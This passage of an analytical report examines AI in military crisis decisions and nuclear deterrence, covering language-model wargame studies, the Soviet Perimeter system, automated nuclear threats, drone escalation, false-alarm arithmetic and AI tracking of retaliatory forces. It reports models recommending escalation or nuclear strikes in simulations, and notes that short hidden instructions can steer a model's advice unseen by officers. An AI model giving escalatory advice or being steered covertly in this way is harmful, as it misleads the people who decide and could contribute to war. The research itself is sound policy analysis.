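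To test the effect of wording, Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This raised the share of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, and had no significant effect on the other five models. Changing the language a model reasons in can have a larger effect. Jensen and colleagues report that in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which casts the model as a strategic adviser, some models recommended a strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

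It is hard to say whether any of these rates is too high, because the benchmark has no right answers and no human experts answered the same questions. If experienced officials would recommend a nuclear threat in 15% of these scenarios, ERNIE's rate would seem too low and GLM's too high. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compared models with people in geopolitical simulations. Both chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, and the people fell somewhere in the middle of the models' range. On political decisions, most models chose much the same diplomatic steps as the people.

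### Fifty words of instructions

Wording can make a model more restrained as well as more aggressive. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the neutral scenario from Rivera and colleagues with Mistral-7B, a small open model, and tried two kinds of fix that need no technical training.

The first change lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. The second added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. The researchers ran each version ten times.

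| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | not stated | 8% |
| Write about balancing goals and risks first | 4.61 | 28% |
| Write about de-escalation first | 2.76 | 57% |

Giving the model a summary of research on escalation did very little. Making it write about ways to de-escalate before choosing an action worked best, and cut nuclear actions from an average of 0.08 per nation in each simulation to zero.

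Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but they tested only one small model in one scenario, which is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. They chose Mistral-7B as a hard test because they expected it to escalate faster than the models in the original study. But its average escalation score before any changes was 6.37, lower than those of GPT-4 (9.78) and GPT-3.5 (20.87) in the same scenario, so the test seems to have been easier than they intended. The changes slowed escalation but did not stop it. With the best prompt, the score on the final day was still 6.5, compared with 11.1 without it.

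A model can also score low on escalation and still give bad advice. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that the score doesn't measure whether a nation protected its interests. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was the most restrained model, and its opponents took advantage of it every time. An adviser that recommends restraint whatever the rival does is biased too, even if most people would prefer that bias in a nuclear crisis.

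The experiment also shows that whoever writes a model's hidden instructions has a lot of power over its advice. If 50 words can more than halve a model's escalation score, a different 50 could presumably raise it, and an officer reading the recommendation may never see those instructions.

### When people take the advice

A language model that plays a president in a simulation makes the decision itself, whereas a leader can reject the advice of a model that serves as an adviser. Most leaders would presumably ignore a suggestion to start a nuclear war over a mining concession, so the most extreme simulation results are the least likely to carry over to real crises.

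A model's bad predictions are more likely to influence a leader than its bad recommendations. A leader who would never let software choose a response might still offload the judgment of what the other side intends to do next, which Payne's models had to predict every turn. On his scale, GPT-5.2's opponents acted on average 43 points more aggressively than it had predicted, while Gemini's acted 55 points less aggressively. Relying on a model like Gemini could lead a cautious president to prepare for an attack that was never coming, even if the model never recommended escalation.

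To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to watch people make crisis decisions with a model's advice. Experiments of this kind do not seem to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, and Jensen and colleagues still listed research on humans and models working together as future work in August 2026. Several exercises come close:

- Jaffer and Jones (2024), in *Artificial Instinct*, had a committee of people and a committee run by GPT-4 handle the same Taiwan crisis, but the two worked in parallel.
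- The exercise in NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, set a NATO team against an AI that played Russia in an Arctic conflict. The AI was the opponent, so it had no reason to give the team good advice.
- The Carnegie Endowment (2024) asked experts to talk through a Chinese blockade of Taiwan in a world with advanced AI. They concluded, partly to their own surprise, that AI could slow decisions down. This was a discussion, so it produced hypotheses and no measurements.

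A proper test could assign officials to teams with no model, teams with a model instructed to favour restraint and teams with a model instructed to favour force, then compare their decisions. Half the teams should write down a decision before they see the advice, because the experiments with aircraft and puzzles suggest that people may be easier to sway when they hear a machine's answer first. The advice should include both predictions about the rival and recommended actions, to show which changes more minds.

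Such an experiment would need many experts. Lamparth and colleagues needed 214 to fill 48 teams. Dividing that many teams among three groups would leave 16 in each, enough to detect a large effect on decisions but probably not a modest one.

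## Does handing decisions to machines change what deters an adversary?

When a government lets machines shape or carry out its response to an attack, it changes what its rivals have to fear. Deterrence means persuading a rival not to act by threatening harm that would outweigh the gain. For this to work, the rival has to believe the threat, know what would trigger the response, and trust that holding back would avoid it.

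The main difficulty with nuclear threats is making them believable, because attacking a country that can retaliate in kind would be close to suicide. The French president Charles de Gaulle doubted that the United States would sacrifice New York to defend Paris. Fear of retaliation would not stop a computer, so a threat that a computer will carry out might be easier to believe.

### Threats that leave something to chance

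In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explained how a threat can work even if nobody would choose to carry it out. Two people are in a rowing boat. If one says "Row, or I'll tip us both over", the other won't believe it. If the first person starts rocking the boat, the other has a reason to row, because the boat might tip over whether or not anyone wants it to. Talking about rocking the boat isn't enough, because the danger has to be real.

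When a government puts forces on alert or starts a limited war, it raises the odds that panic, a false alarm or a misread move will lead to all-out war. It has to do something that leaves everyone less sure of keeping control because, as Schelling notes, it can't simply announce that it was 2% ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7% ready today.

Threatening only a risk of war also makes it easier for a government to avoid fighting without losing its credibility. If the government threatens certain war and its rival goes ahead anyway, the government must either fight or lose its credibility. If it threatens a one-in-twenty chance of war, it will probably avoid war, and the threat will remain credible. As Schelling points out, someone who survives one round of Russian roulette has no reason to think the next round is safer.

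The danger adds up, though. Schelling considers a tactic that exposes both sides to a 1% risk of disaster for every week the rival refuses to comply. After ten weeks the total risk is almost 10%, and after a year it is 41%. He therefore thinks the tactic makes sense only if the rival can comply quickly.

Schelling's threat, in its ideal form, is a black box with a roulette wheel inside. The wheel spins once a day, and one result sets off total war. The box's owner tells the rival the odds, demonstrates that nobody can stop the box, and lets it run until the rival gives in. Schelling suggests in a footnote that a more automatic box may make the tactic less risky, because the rival has less reason to hold out hoping the owner will lose their nerve.

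Military AI would be a poor substitute for Schelling's black box as a deterrent. Schelling's rival knows the odds that the box will start a war and can see that it is running. But nobody knows how often an AI system would misread a crisis, and outsiders can't easily see its settings. If the rival underestimates the danger, both sides run the risk and neither is deterred.

Schelling's other image is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and one throws the steering wheel out of the window. The other driver then knows that a crash is certain unless he swerves. Automated retaliation is supposed to work this way, by responding whenever the rival crosses a line and never otherwise. But any real system could also fire when nobody has crossed the line, so its owner also takes on some of the black box's risk.

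### Perimeter

The closest thing to a real doomsday machine is Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union built to retaliate even if an American strike killed its leaders. Researchers agree on part of how it works: special rockets transmit launch orders by radio straight to missiles in their silos, bypassing the usual chain of command.

*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes a test on 13 November 1984. A radio station near Moscow sent a launch order to a rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to a long-range missile, which launched from its silo toward a test area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both launches, which at first looked like an ordinary test.

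Researchers disagree about whether a person or a machine gives the launch order. Blair, who interviewed people who designed and operated the system, describes it as almost wholly automatic. In a crisis, the General Staff sends the radio station part of the codes that unlock the missiles. If the station's equipment then detects nuclear explosions nearby and a break in communications with the General Staff, it forms the launch order and transmits it. A small team carries out "certain mechanical procedures". Blair wrote that Russia still kept the system on alert in 1993.

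Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, gives people a larger role. In his account, a reserve command post could order a launch only if the leadership had authorised it in advance, nuclear explosions had been confirmed, and the post had established that the leadership and the main command centre were gone. He says Soviet documents show that the system never ran fully automatically, though it is unknown how much freedom the operators had. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising the journalist Nicholas Thompson's reporting, describes one man in a hidden bunker with a launch button.

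Podvig has the better evidence on whether Perimeter was fully automated. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) quotes a 1985 document by Oleg Belyakov, a senior Communist Party official responsible for the arms industry. Belyakov complained that nobody had paid adequate attention to a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system". IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* cites a Wired story that says Perimeter came online that same year. Belyakov is unlikely to have asked for a fully automated system if the country had just switched one on. However, Podvig calls the Soviet record fragmentary, and Blair's sources had worked on Perimeter.

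The practical difference may be smaller than the dispute suggests, because a few officers in a bunker with launch codes and no answer from Moscow might simply act on what the instruments show.

Belyakov wanted the automatic system to come with "a notification to the adversary" because a secret doomsday machine deters nobody, as Dr. Strangelove explains in Stanley Kubrick's film. Perimeter was secret until the early 1990s, so it can't have done much to deter American leaders. It may have been more useful for reassuring Soviet leaders, who had less reason to launch at the first alarm if they trusted that retaliation would happen without them.

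Publicising an automatic system might not have helped either. Podvig notes that when the Soviet Union pledged in 1982 never to use nuclear weapons first, the pledge drew considerable scepticism. To prove that the system existed, Moscow might have had to reveal enough about its radio links and sensors to help the United States disable them.

### An automated threat over Estonia

In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more convincing to the people it targets. They surveyed 800 members of the British public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 British members of parliament in October 2024.

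Participants first read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there but did not mention nuclear weapons. Participants then read that he had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO ignored this warning. In one version of the threat, Putin kept control of the launch. In the other, AI would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected the missiles or aircraft. Each member of the public read one version, and the MPs read both in random order.

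In the 2023 survey, mentioning nuclear weapons had a large effect even without automation. The share of people who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35% to 56%, and support for crossing it fell from 54% to 45%. The table shows the additional effect of automation.

| Automated threat compared with human-controlled threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
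|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | No significant difference | Lower |
| Expected chance of mistaken nuclear use if NATO does not cross it | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

The 2023 survey stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the later surveys because a real system might include an override. The public respondents in those surveys still found the automated threat more believable.

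The MPs' answers are harder to explain. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% for both threats, yet support for crossing the line was about 9 percentage points lower when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for a machine, which nobody can bargain with, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The difference could also be partly noise, since it was only 0.18 points on a seven-point scale in a sample of 117.

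Even 39% is surprisingly low. In the scenario, British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was switched on and would launch automatically, so anyone who fully accepted this should have put the chance close to 100%. The MPs apparently doubted that the machine would work, or suspected that Putin could still stop it. They would have more reason for doubt in a real crisis, because intelligence agencies might struggle to confirm what a rival's launch software would do.

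Schwartz and Horowitz argue that fear of accidents might help the side making the threat, since it makes nuclear war seem more likely. This seems doubtful, because a threat works by making obedience safer than defiance, and people gain less by obeying if they think a machine may misfire anyway. Automation raised the public's estimates of nuclear use by about the same amount whether or not NATO obeyed. The MPs thought that obeying a human-controlled threat would cut the chance of nuclear use by 12.2 percentage points (from 38.5% to 26.3%), compared with 10.9 points for an automated threat (from 39.1% to 28.2%).

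Automation can make a nuclear threat more frightening without making compliance more worthwhile. A leader might still be tempted to comply, since the 2023 survey and the MPs' answers both suggest that frightened people are somewhat more willing to back down. But those responses concerned a hypothetical crisis, and a government facing a real one would also consider its allies and what Russia would demand next.

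### Machines in a conventional crisis

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a RAND study led by Yuna Huh Wong, used a wargame in which both people and machines could make decisions to explore crises without nuclear launch systems. Players set their weapons to different levels of autonomy to show resolve, much as Schelling would have predicted. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to escalation the players had not intended.

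Suppose a commander lets a ship's defences fire without waiting for approval, to show a rival that the next provocation will be dangerous. The rival sends its usual patrol to show that it isn't intimidated. The patrol comes slightly too close, and the ship fires within seconds. RAND calls the escalation in its game inadvertent, but accidental would be a better word for this case, because no leader intended the shots.

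The commander's signal might also fail because the rival never sees it. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* notes that autonomous and remotely piloted systems are difficult to tell apart in practice. A rival watching a drone might not know whether a person or a program will decide if it fires. The commander would have to announce the setting, and the rival might dismiss the announcement as a bluff.

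RAND also concludes that machines will probably be worse than people at interpreting deterrence signals, especially signals of de-escalation. A pilot who sees another aircraft turn away may recognise an attempt to calm things down. Software can detect this only if its designers allowed for it, and they may have spent far more effort on detecting attacks.

A single wargame can't show that autonomy caused the escalation. The same players might have escalated with human-controlled weapons, or different players might have held back. The result also depends on how the game's designers chose to have the machines behave, so a rule that made them quick to fire could have produced the finding by itself. RAND calls the study exploratory. It shows one way escalation could happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often it would.

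### Losing a drone

Lin-Greenberg's drone wargames included the comparison that RAND's lacked. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), national security practitioners planned a response after a rival shot down an American military aircraft. Lin-Greenberg randomly varied whether the aircraft had a crew, kept the rest of the scenario the same, and repeated the games with different groups. He reports in War on the Rocks that using drones led to less escalation than using crewed aircraft. Survey experiments with military officers supported the finding.

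He gives two main reasons for this restraint. Leaders who lose only a machine feel less need to weaken the rival's forces or defend their own reputation, and they are less angry. They can also keep the loss quiet more easily. In 1960, the United States claimed that a missing U-2 spy plane had been studying the weather, but the Soviet Union disproved this by revealing that it had captured the pilot.

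Two incidents in 2015 fit this pattern. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The comparison is fairly good because the countries and the region were the same, although the jet was also far more valuable than the drone.

Price can't be the whole explanation, because Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone worth about $130 million in June 2019 and the United States did not bomb Iran in return. "We had nobody in the drone," President Trump said, adding that a crew would have made a big difference. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) credits the lack of a crew with preventing a wider war. That is plausible, but the United States nearly retaliated anyway. Trump approved strikes on Iranian targets, then called them off, saying the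 expected 150 deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of a drone.

Drones are also easier to send because states lose less when one is destroyed. Lin-Greenberg argues that drones lead states to use force more often but also help limit escalation. A president who would not risk a pilot over a rival's coast may risk a drone there, and the rival may shoot at it when it would have hesitated to kill a pilot. In this way, drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", as Lin-Greenberg writes in a later book quoted in MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*.

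Whether drones make serious clashes more or less common depends on how much they lower the risk per mission and how many more missions they encourage. In an invented example, a country flies 10 crewed missions a year near a rival, and each has a 2% chance of causing a clash that leads to serious retaliation, for an average of 0.2 such clashes a year. If drones cut the chance to 0.5% but the country flies 50 missions, the average rises to 0.25. With 20 missions, it falls to 0.1. Lin-Greenberg's wargames provide evidence about the risk after an aircraft is lost, but they start with the aircraft already in the air, so they can't show how many more missions drones encourage.

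Evidence on whether uncrewed weapons make states more willing to start wars is weaker. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation completed in 2023, mathematically modelled a confrontation between two major powers over a third country. It found that autonomous weapons might make war more likely by improving the chances of success, lowering the economic costs and increasing the political benefits of fighting, but none of these effects was guaranteed. It also found that robotic technology had no significant effect on Russian public support for a military intervention.

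A state that holds back after losing a drone may still retaliate after a drone hits it. The Iranian drone that killed six Americans in Kuwait in 2026 had no crew, but that gave the United States no reason to be less angry about the deaths. The most dangerous combination may be automated weapons facing crewed ships and aircraft, because automation makes a hasty first shot more likely and human deaths make retaliation more likely.

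The restraint that helps in a crisis can weaken deterrence beforehand. American troops stationed in allied countries deter attacks partly because killing them would put enormous pressure on the United States to fight. An attacker might expect a much milder response to destroying drones. RAND's wargame also suggested that crewed systems may be better for deterrence, but that replacing them with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment.

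### AI advice that rivals can't see

The evidence on uncrewed aircraft and automatic launch says little about decision-support systems such as Maven.

Lin-Greenberg's findings concern the risk to human life when a person on the ground flies the drone. Replacing that person with software could change the result. A government might be angrier if a rival's software shot down its drone, or it might be more willing to accept that the act was unintentional. Schwartz and Horowitz studied the effect of who decides on a launch, and their participants learned about the machine from the threat itself. Even within the nuclear field, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, consider early warning and command separately from the aircraft and missiles that deliver the weapons. Early-warning systems have long relied heavily on automation to alert their operators, which is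 very different from letting software launch a missile.

A rival usually can't tell whether an officer wrote an assessment or approved one from a chatbot. Cognitive offloading may therefore create the kind of risk that Schelling described, but not its deterrent effect. If a defence ministry's staff accept most of what their software concludes about a rival's intentions, the ministry has given up some control over whether a crisis turns into a war, but the rival doesn't know this and has no extra reason to back down. Schelling recognised that this kind of risk can exist whether or not the governments involved realise it.

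A defense ministry could announce that it relies on AI, but this would be a weak threat because a person could still overrule the software. The announcement would also give a rival a reason to feed the software false data.

AI advice could do more harm to understanding, the other half of deterrence. Suppose a government moves an aircraft carrier 200 kilometres back from a disputed coast as a concession. Software that tracks military readiness might record only that the carrier has moved and that its aircraft can still reach the coast. That summary would be accurate, but an officer who read nothing else would miss the concession.

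## Could reliance on AI make nuclear war more likely?

A missed concession is most dangerous between nuclear-armed rivals, whose leaders may have only minutes to decide whether to fire. Reliance on AI could make nuclear war more likely if officers believe a false alarm, if a government concludes that its weapons would not survive an attack because surveillance has improved, or if a government loosens its control over launches because it fears a quick conventional defeat. AI could also make war less likely by catching false alarms. Nobody has the evidence to show which effects are bigger.

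AI seems to play a small part in nuclear forces so far. The analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, June 2026) that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The one nuclear use they mention is cybersecurity for nuclear command, control and communications, the network that carries warnings to leaders and launch orders to forces.

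### When striking first looks better

Suppose a government would suffer damage L1 in a war it started and L2 if its rival struck first. L1 is smaller because striking first destroys some of the weapons the rival would have fired. A government that waits suffers L2 if the rival attacks and no damage otherwise. Let p be the government's estimate of the probability that the rival is about to attack. The expected damage from waiting is then p × L2, so striking first looks better once p is greater than L1/L2.

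As an invented example, suppose L2 is 100 and L1 is 80. The threshold is then 0.8, so leaders would have to be more than 80% sure of an attack before striking first looked better. If better surveillance let them destroy more of the rival's missiles on the ground, and L1 fell to 40, the threshold would fall to 0.4. Leaders who were between 40% and 80% sure of an attack would now see striking first as the better choice, even though the rival had done nothing new.

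The rival can make the same calculation. It knows that its opponent now needs less certainty to attack, so it has more reason to expect an attack, which raises its own p. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which is mainly about the race to build AI as capable as people, includes a formula for a government that hopes to gain from a first strike. The attacker wins a prize V if the strike succeeds, which has probability π, and suffers damage D if it fails. It also suffers a loss I either way. Striking is worthwhile once V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. With invented values of 100 for D and 5 for I, V would have to exceed 950 if the strike had a 10% chance of success, 110 at 50%, and about 17 at 90%.

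This formula treats waiting as safe, so it leaves out the fear that the rival will attack. The L1/L2 model does not include any reward for winning. In both models, AI makes war more tempting if it makes a first strike more likely to succeed.

The L1/L2 model leaves out a lot. It gives leaders one choice at one moment, although real leaders can also disperse their forces, put them on alert or call the other side. It assumes that peace brings no losses and that leaders know L1 and L2, though no government has ever had to measure them. It also ignores allies, the nuclear taboo and the horror of killing millions of people. An L1 of 40 could still mean losing several cities, and many leaders would refuse to choose that even if they were fairly sure an attack was coming. The model shows which way AI might push a decision, but it can't show how likely war is.

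### What an alarm is worth

A warning system changes p. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that leaders in a crisis put the chance of an imminent attack at 1%. Their warning system raises an alarm in 95% of cases when an attack is coming and 1% when one isn't. In 10,000 such crises, 100 would involve a real attack, and the system would detect 95 of those attacks. The other 9,900 crises would produce 99 false alarms, so 95 of the 194 alarms, or 49%, would be correct.

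| What leaders know (invented numbers) | Chance of attack | Above 0.8? | Above 0.4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a crisis but no reading yet | 1% | No | No |
| One alarm, read correctly | 49% | No | Yes |
| One alarm, with "95% accurate" read as 95% certain | 95% (mistaken) | Yes | Yes |
| One alarm, from a system with a 0.1% false-alarm rate | 91% | Yes | Yes |
| Two alarms from independent systems | 99% | Yes | Yes |
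| One alarm, while an independent system shows nothing | 5% | No | No |

A user who hears that the system is "95% accurate" and concludes that an alarm is 95% certain to be real crosses both the 0.4 and 0.8 thresholds. A user who calculates the probability correctly crosses only the 0.4 threshold. Training people to interpret alarms correctly would therefore prevent a mistaken war when the threshold is 0.8, but not when a first strike has become so attractive that the threshold is 0.4.

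The same confusion could arise with software the Pentagon is now trying to buy. In September 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for a system that would combine satellite images, radar and intelligence reports into "confidence-scored alerts" about space and missile threats, according to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026). The system should produce results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. The alerts could go to human analysts or to automated processes.

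The request isn't specifically for nuclear warning, but anyone using such a score in a nuclear crisis would need to know what it measures. A score of 95% might mean that a signal closely resembles a missile, that 95% of similar alerts have been right, or that there is a 95% chance the country is under attack. Only the last of these is p. According to the Irregular Warfare Center, the Soviet system gave its highest confidence level to the false alarm that Petrov doubted in 1983.

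The accuracy figures may be unreliable. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that developers would have to train such software on simulated data because there have been too few real nuclear attacks to learn from. Hackers or a rival might also feed it false signals. A military can learn a system's false-alarm rate fairly well, since every day without an attack tests it, but its estimate of how many real attacks the system would catch depends on simulations and test launches.

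AI could still improve early warning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to filter out false missile tracks using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other software could compare the heat from a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or detect odd readings from a failing sensor. Detecting sensor failures looks especially useful, because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms.

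Fewer false alarms would be an improvement, but each one that remained would be more convincing. Cutting the false-alarm rate in the example from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the number of false alarms in 10,000 crises from 99 to about 10. Because 91% of all alarms would then be real, leaders with a threshold of 0.8 would act on a single alarm. They would go to war over all 10 false alarms, although they would have ignored all 99 from the less accurate system. The more accurate system would make them safer only if they kept waiting for confirmation.

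A second, independent system provides much of that confirmation. In the example, if a second system with the original accuracy also raises the alarm, the chance of an attack rises to 99%, and if it shows nothing, the chance drops to 5%. This works only if the two systems fail for different reasons and leaders can see both results instead of a single merged score.

Even after a system accurately detects a launch, people still have to make the hardest judgment, which is whether the launch is a real threat. Agahi notes that this requires an understanding of the political and military situation that AI may lack. For the first few minutes, a rocket carrying a satellite can look similar to one carrying a warhead.

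### Does earlier detection buy time?

Some argue that faster software could make nuclear war less likely by giving leaders more time to think. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so every minute saved on analysis leaves another minute to check the warning. Horowitz argues that this could ease the mental load on leaders and reduce the pressure to respond hastily to a false warning.

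Critics expect reliance on AI to make nuclear war more likely. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that AI-enabled warfare will leave less time for human judgment, and that an algorithm may give commanders under pressure a list of options that omits more creative responses.

Software that detects a launch sooner gives leaders more time to check the warning or prepare a response, but software that appears to detect preparations for a launch also gives them a chance to strike first. American planners call action before a missile leaves the ground "left of launch". The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that the US military is increasingly building AI into systems that predict launches, and argues that this could encourage pre-emptive strikes on nuclear forces. The danger is plausible because preparations are much more ambiguous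 than a missile in flight. A convoy of missile trucks leaving its base might be getting ready to fire or trying to avoid being hit.

### Finding the weapons that would retaliate

AI could also threaten second-strike capability. Governments hide their retaliatory weapons mainly by moving them, on trucks or in submarines. Horowitz describes how drones might watch mobile missile launchers while software combines reports from many sources quickly enough to follow the launchers almost in real time. At sea, sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect passing submarines. Task Force Ocean, a US Navy research effort, tried to build ocean datasets and train software to outperform people at tracking.

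A government that thinks its rival can find these weapons may feel it has to use them before it loses them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that such a government would have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of an attack seriously. In the warning example, this amounts to making the alarm more sensitive. The alarm then catches more attacks but also produces more false alarms, at a time when the government is most inclined to believe them.

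Horowitz's main reply is that an attacker can find a weapon and still fail to destroy it. The attacker has to pass a launcher's position to the forces that will strike it, and the launcher keeps moving while the missile is on its way. A launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be up to 20 kilometres away after half an hour. Submarines are even harder to target, because an underwater drone following one has limited power, must stay quiet and can't easily send messages through water.

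The attacker also has to hit nearly everything at once. Suppose a country has 60 mobile launchers and each has a 95% chance of being destroyed, independently of the others. Three would survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 60 would be under 5%. With only 10 launchers, the chance would be 60%. (These are invented figures, and real failures would not be independent, since a cloud or a broken data link could save many launchers together.)

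The size of the arsenal therefore matters a lot. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a June 2025 paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer for SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, concludes that large and varied arsenals will probably stay relatively secure in the near term, while smaller ones may become more vulnerable. It identifies India, North Korea and Pakistan as having smaller, less varied forces. It also says that concern about advanced American conventional weapons is probably one reason China is building more nuclear weapons.

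Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks AI could weaken even a large arsenal by the mid-2030s. In his scenario, radar satellites find mobile launchers and submarines' wakes, laser-based satellites detect submarines as deep as 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones then follow the submarines. Submarine-launched missiles on low trajectories could travel 2,000 kilometres in 10 minutes. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour would move less than 7 kilometres in that time, which would partly answer Horowitz's point about moving launchers. Tens of thousands of interceptors in space would shoot down any of the defender's missiles that survived.

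Building both the weapons for a first strike and a shield against retaliation is currently too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. Pimpale argues that AI could do most of the design, testing and paperwork, cutting costs roughly tenfold. That would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. In Pimpale's example of a clearly cost-effective shield, interceptors cost $100,000, which would take a hundredfold cut. At that price, a country with a big lead in AI could afford both.

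By Pimpale's own figures, even a tenfold cut in costs looks difficult. At two American rocket companies, research and development account for 28% to 48% of spending, and administration and sales for another 21% to 22%. The remaining 31% to 51% goes on making and launching the rockets, so even if AI made everything else free, costs would fall only to between a third and a half of what they are now. A tenfold cut would also require AI to remove about two-thirds or more of the production costs, which include welding, materials and parts. Pimpale expects larger savings on military products because they involve more paperwork, and he thinks many parts are expensive mainly because of testing. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that costs would fall tenfold.

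Defenders would be slow to respond if he is right. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, the next American type to carry nuclear missiles, began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. But the attacker would also have to build thousands of satellites and interceptors, and rivals could watch many of the launches.

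Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that AI can't give any country total dominance while its rivals keep a secure second strike. A country with a large lead in AI might therefore want to find its rivals' submarines for reasons that have little to do with starting a nuclear war, but those rivals would still see the search as a threat.

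The argument that "tracking is not destroying" gives good reason to think a first strike would fail, but less reassurance about how frightened governments will act. Pimpale argues that states may build more weapons, shorten their decision times and rely more on early launches as soon as they believe AI could weaken their deterrent, even if the satellites are unfinished. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) similarly warns that fear of falling behind may push a state to control its nuclear forces in riskier ways. A government can't inspect a rival's tracking software, so it may greatly overestimate what the software can do.

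### Conventional wars that turn nuclear

Fast conventional warfare could have a similar effect. If a government thinks AI could help an enemy destroy its army or kill its leaders within hours, it may fear having no time to decide carefully about nuclear weapons. It might adopt launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report incoming missiles, before any land. Or it might pre-delegate authority, giving commanders permission in advance to launch if they lose contact with the leadership. Either policy makes retaliation harder for an enemy to prevent, but also makes a mistaken launch more likely.

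Horowitz replies that nuclear war plans already assume conventional fighting has gone badly, so planners are used to short deadlines and desperate situations. In his view, even a rapid conventional defeat would not necessarily undermine deterrence. He concedes that the argument is weaker where conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, because an attack on one then threatens the other.

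Nuclear and conventional forces often share equipment, which SIPRI's June 2025 paper, concentrating on AI outside nuclear systems, calls entanglement. American early-warning satellites watch for both nuclear and conventional attacks, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. One side might use AI to plan a cyberattack on a satellite in order to win a conventional battle. If that satellite also serves the other side's nuclear forces, the other side may respond as if its deterrent were under attack, which would be inadvertent escalation.

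Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones to hit Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar, and Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of 2024 lists drone strikes among the air attacks that might justify using nuclear weapons. Russia has not responded to any of these strikes with nuclear weapons, which shows that conventional attacks can hit nuclear forces without causing a nuclear war. However, a state that expected a nuclear attack might have reacted very differently to losing a radar.

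SIPRI also looks at decision-support systems that arrange information, predict events or recommend actions but have no formal role in nuclear decisions. Even a system that only arranges information can influence a leader through its layout and wording. An enemy's bomber exercise might look routine in a list of 40 exercises that year but alarming at the top of a screen headed "recent threats". The paper's main conclusion is that such systems may leave people formally in charge while weakening "the conditions needed to exercise human input" at earlier stages, when staff gather, analyse and pass on intelligence.

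This fits what happened with the report on the Chinese ship's cargo. But one piece of SIPRI's evidence is weaker than it looks. The paper says Rivera and colleagues found that language models often chose more escalatory options than human participants did, but their simulation had no human participants.

A bad assessment can do more damage in a country that can launch quickly. SIPRI says Russia and the United States keep some weapons ready to fire within minutes. France has no launch-on-warning policy, while China and India typically store warheads separately from their launchers in peacetime. Officials in India might discover a mistake while crews were still fitting the warheads, but an American president might have only a few minutes to find one.

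In France, Russia and the United States, one leader can order a nuclear launch, whereas China may require approval from a group. SIPRI thinks several layers of human approval could reduce the risk. This would help more if the people approving a launch had separate sources of information.

### Do militaries want to keep control?

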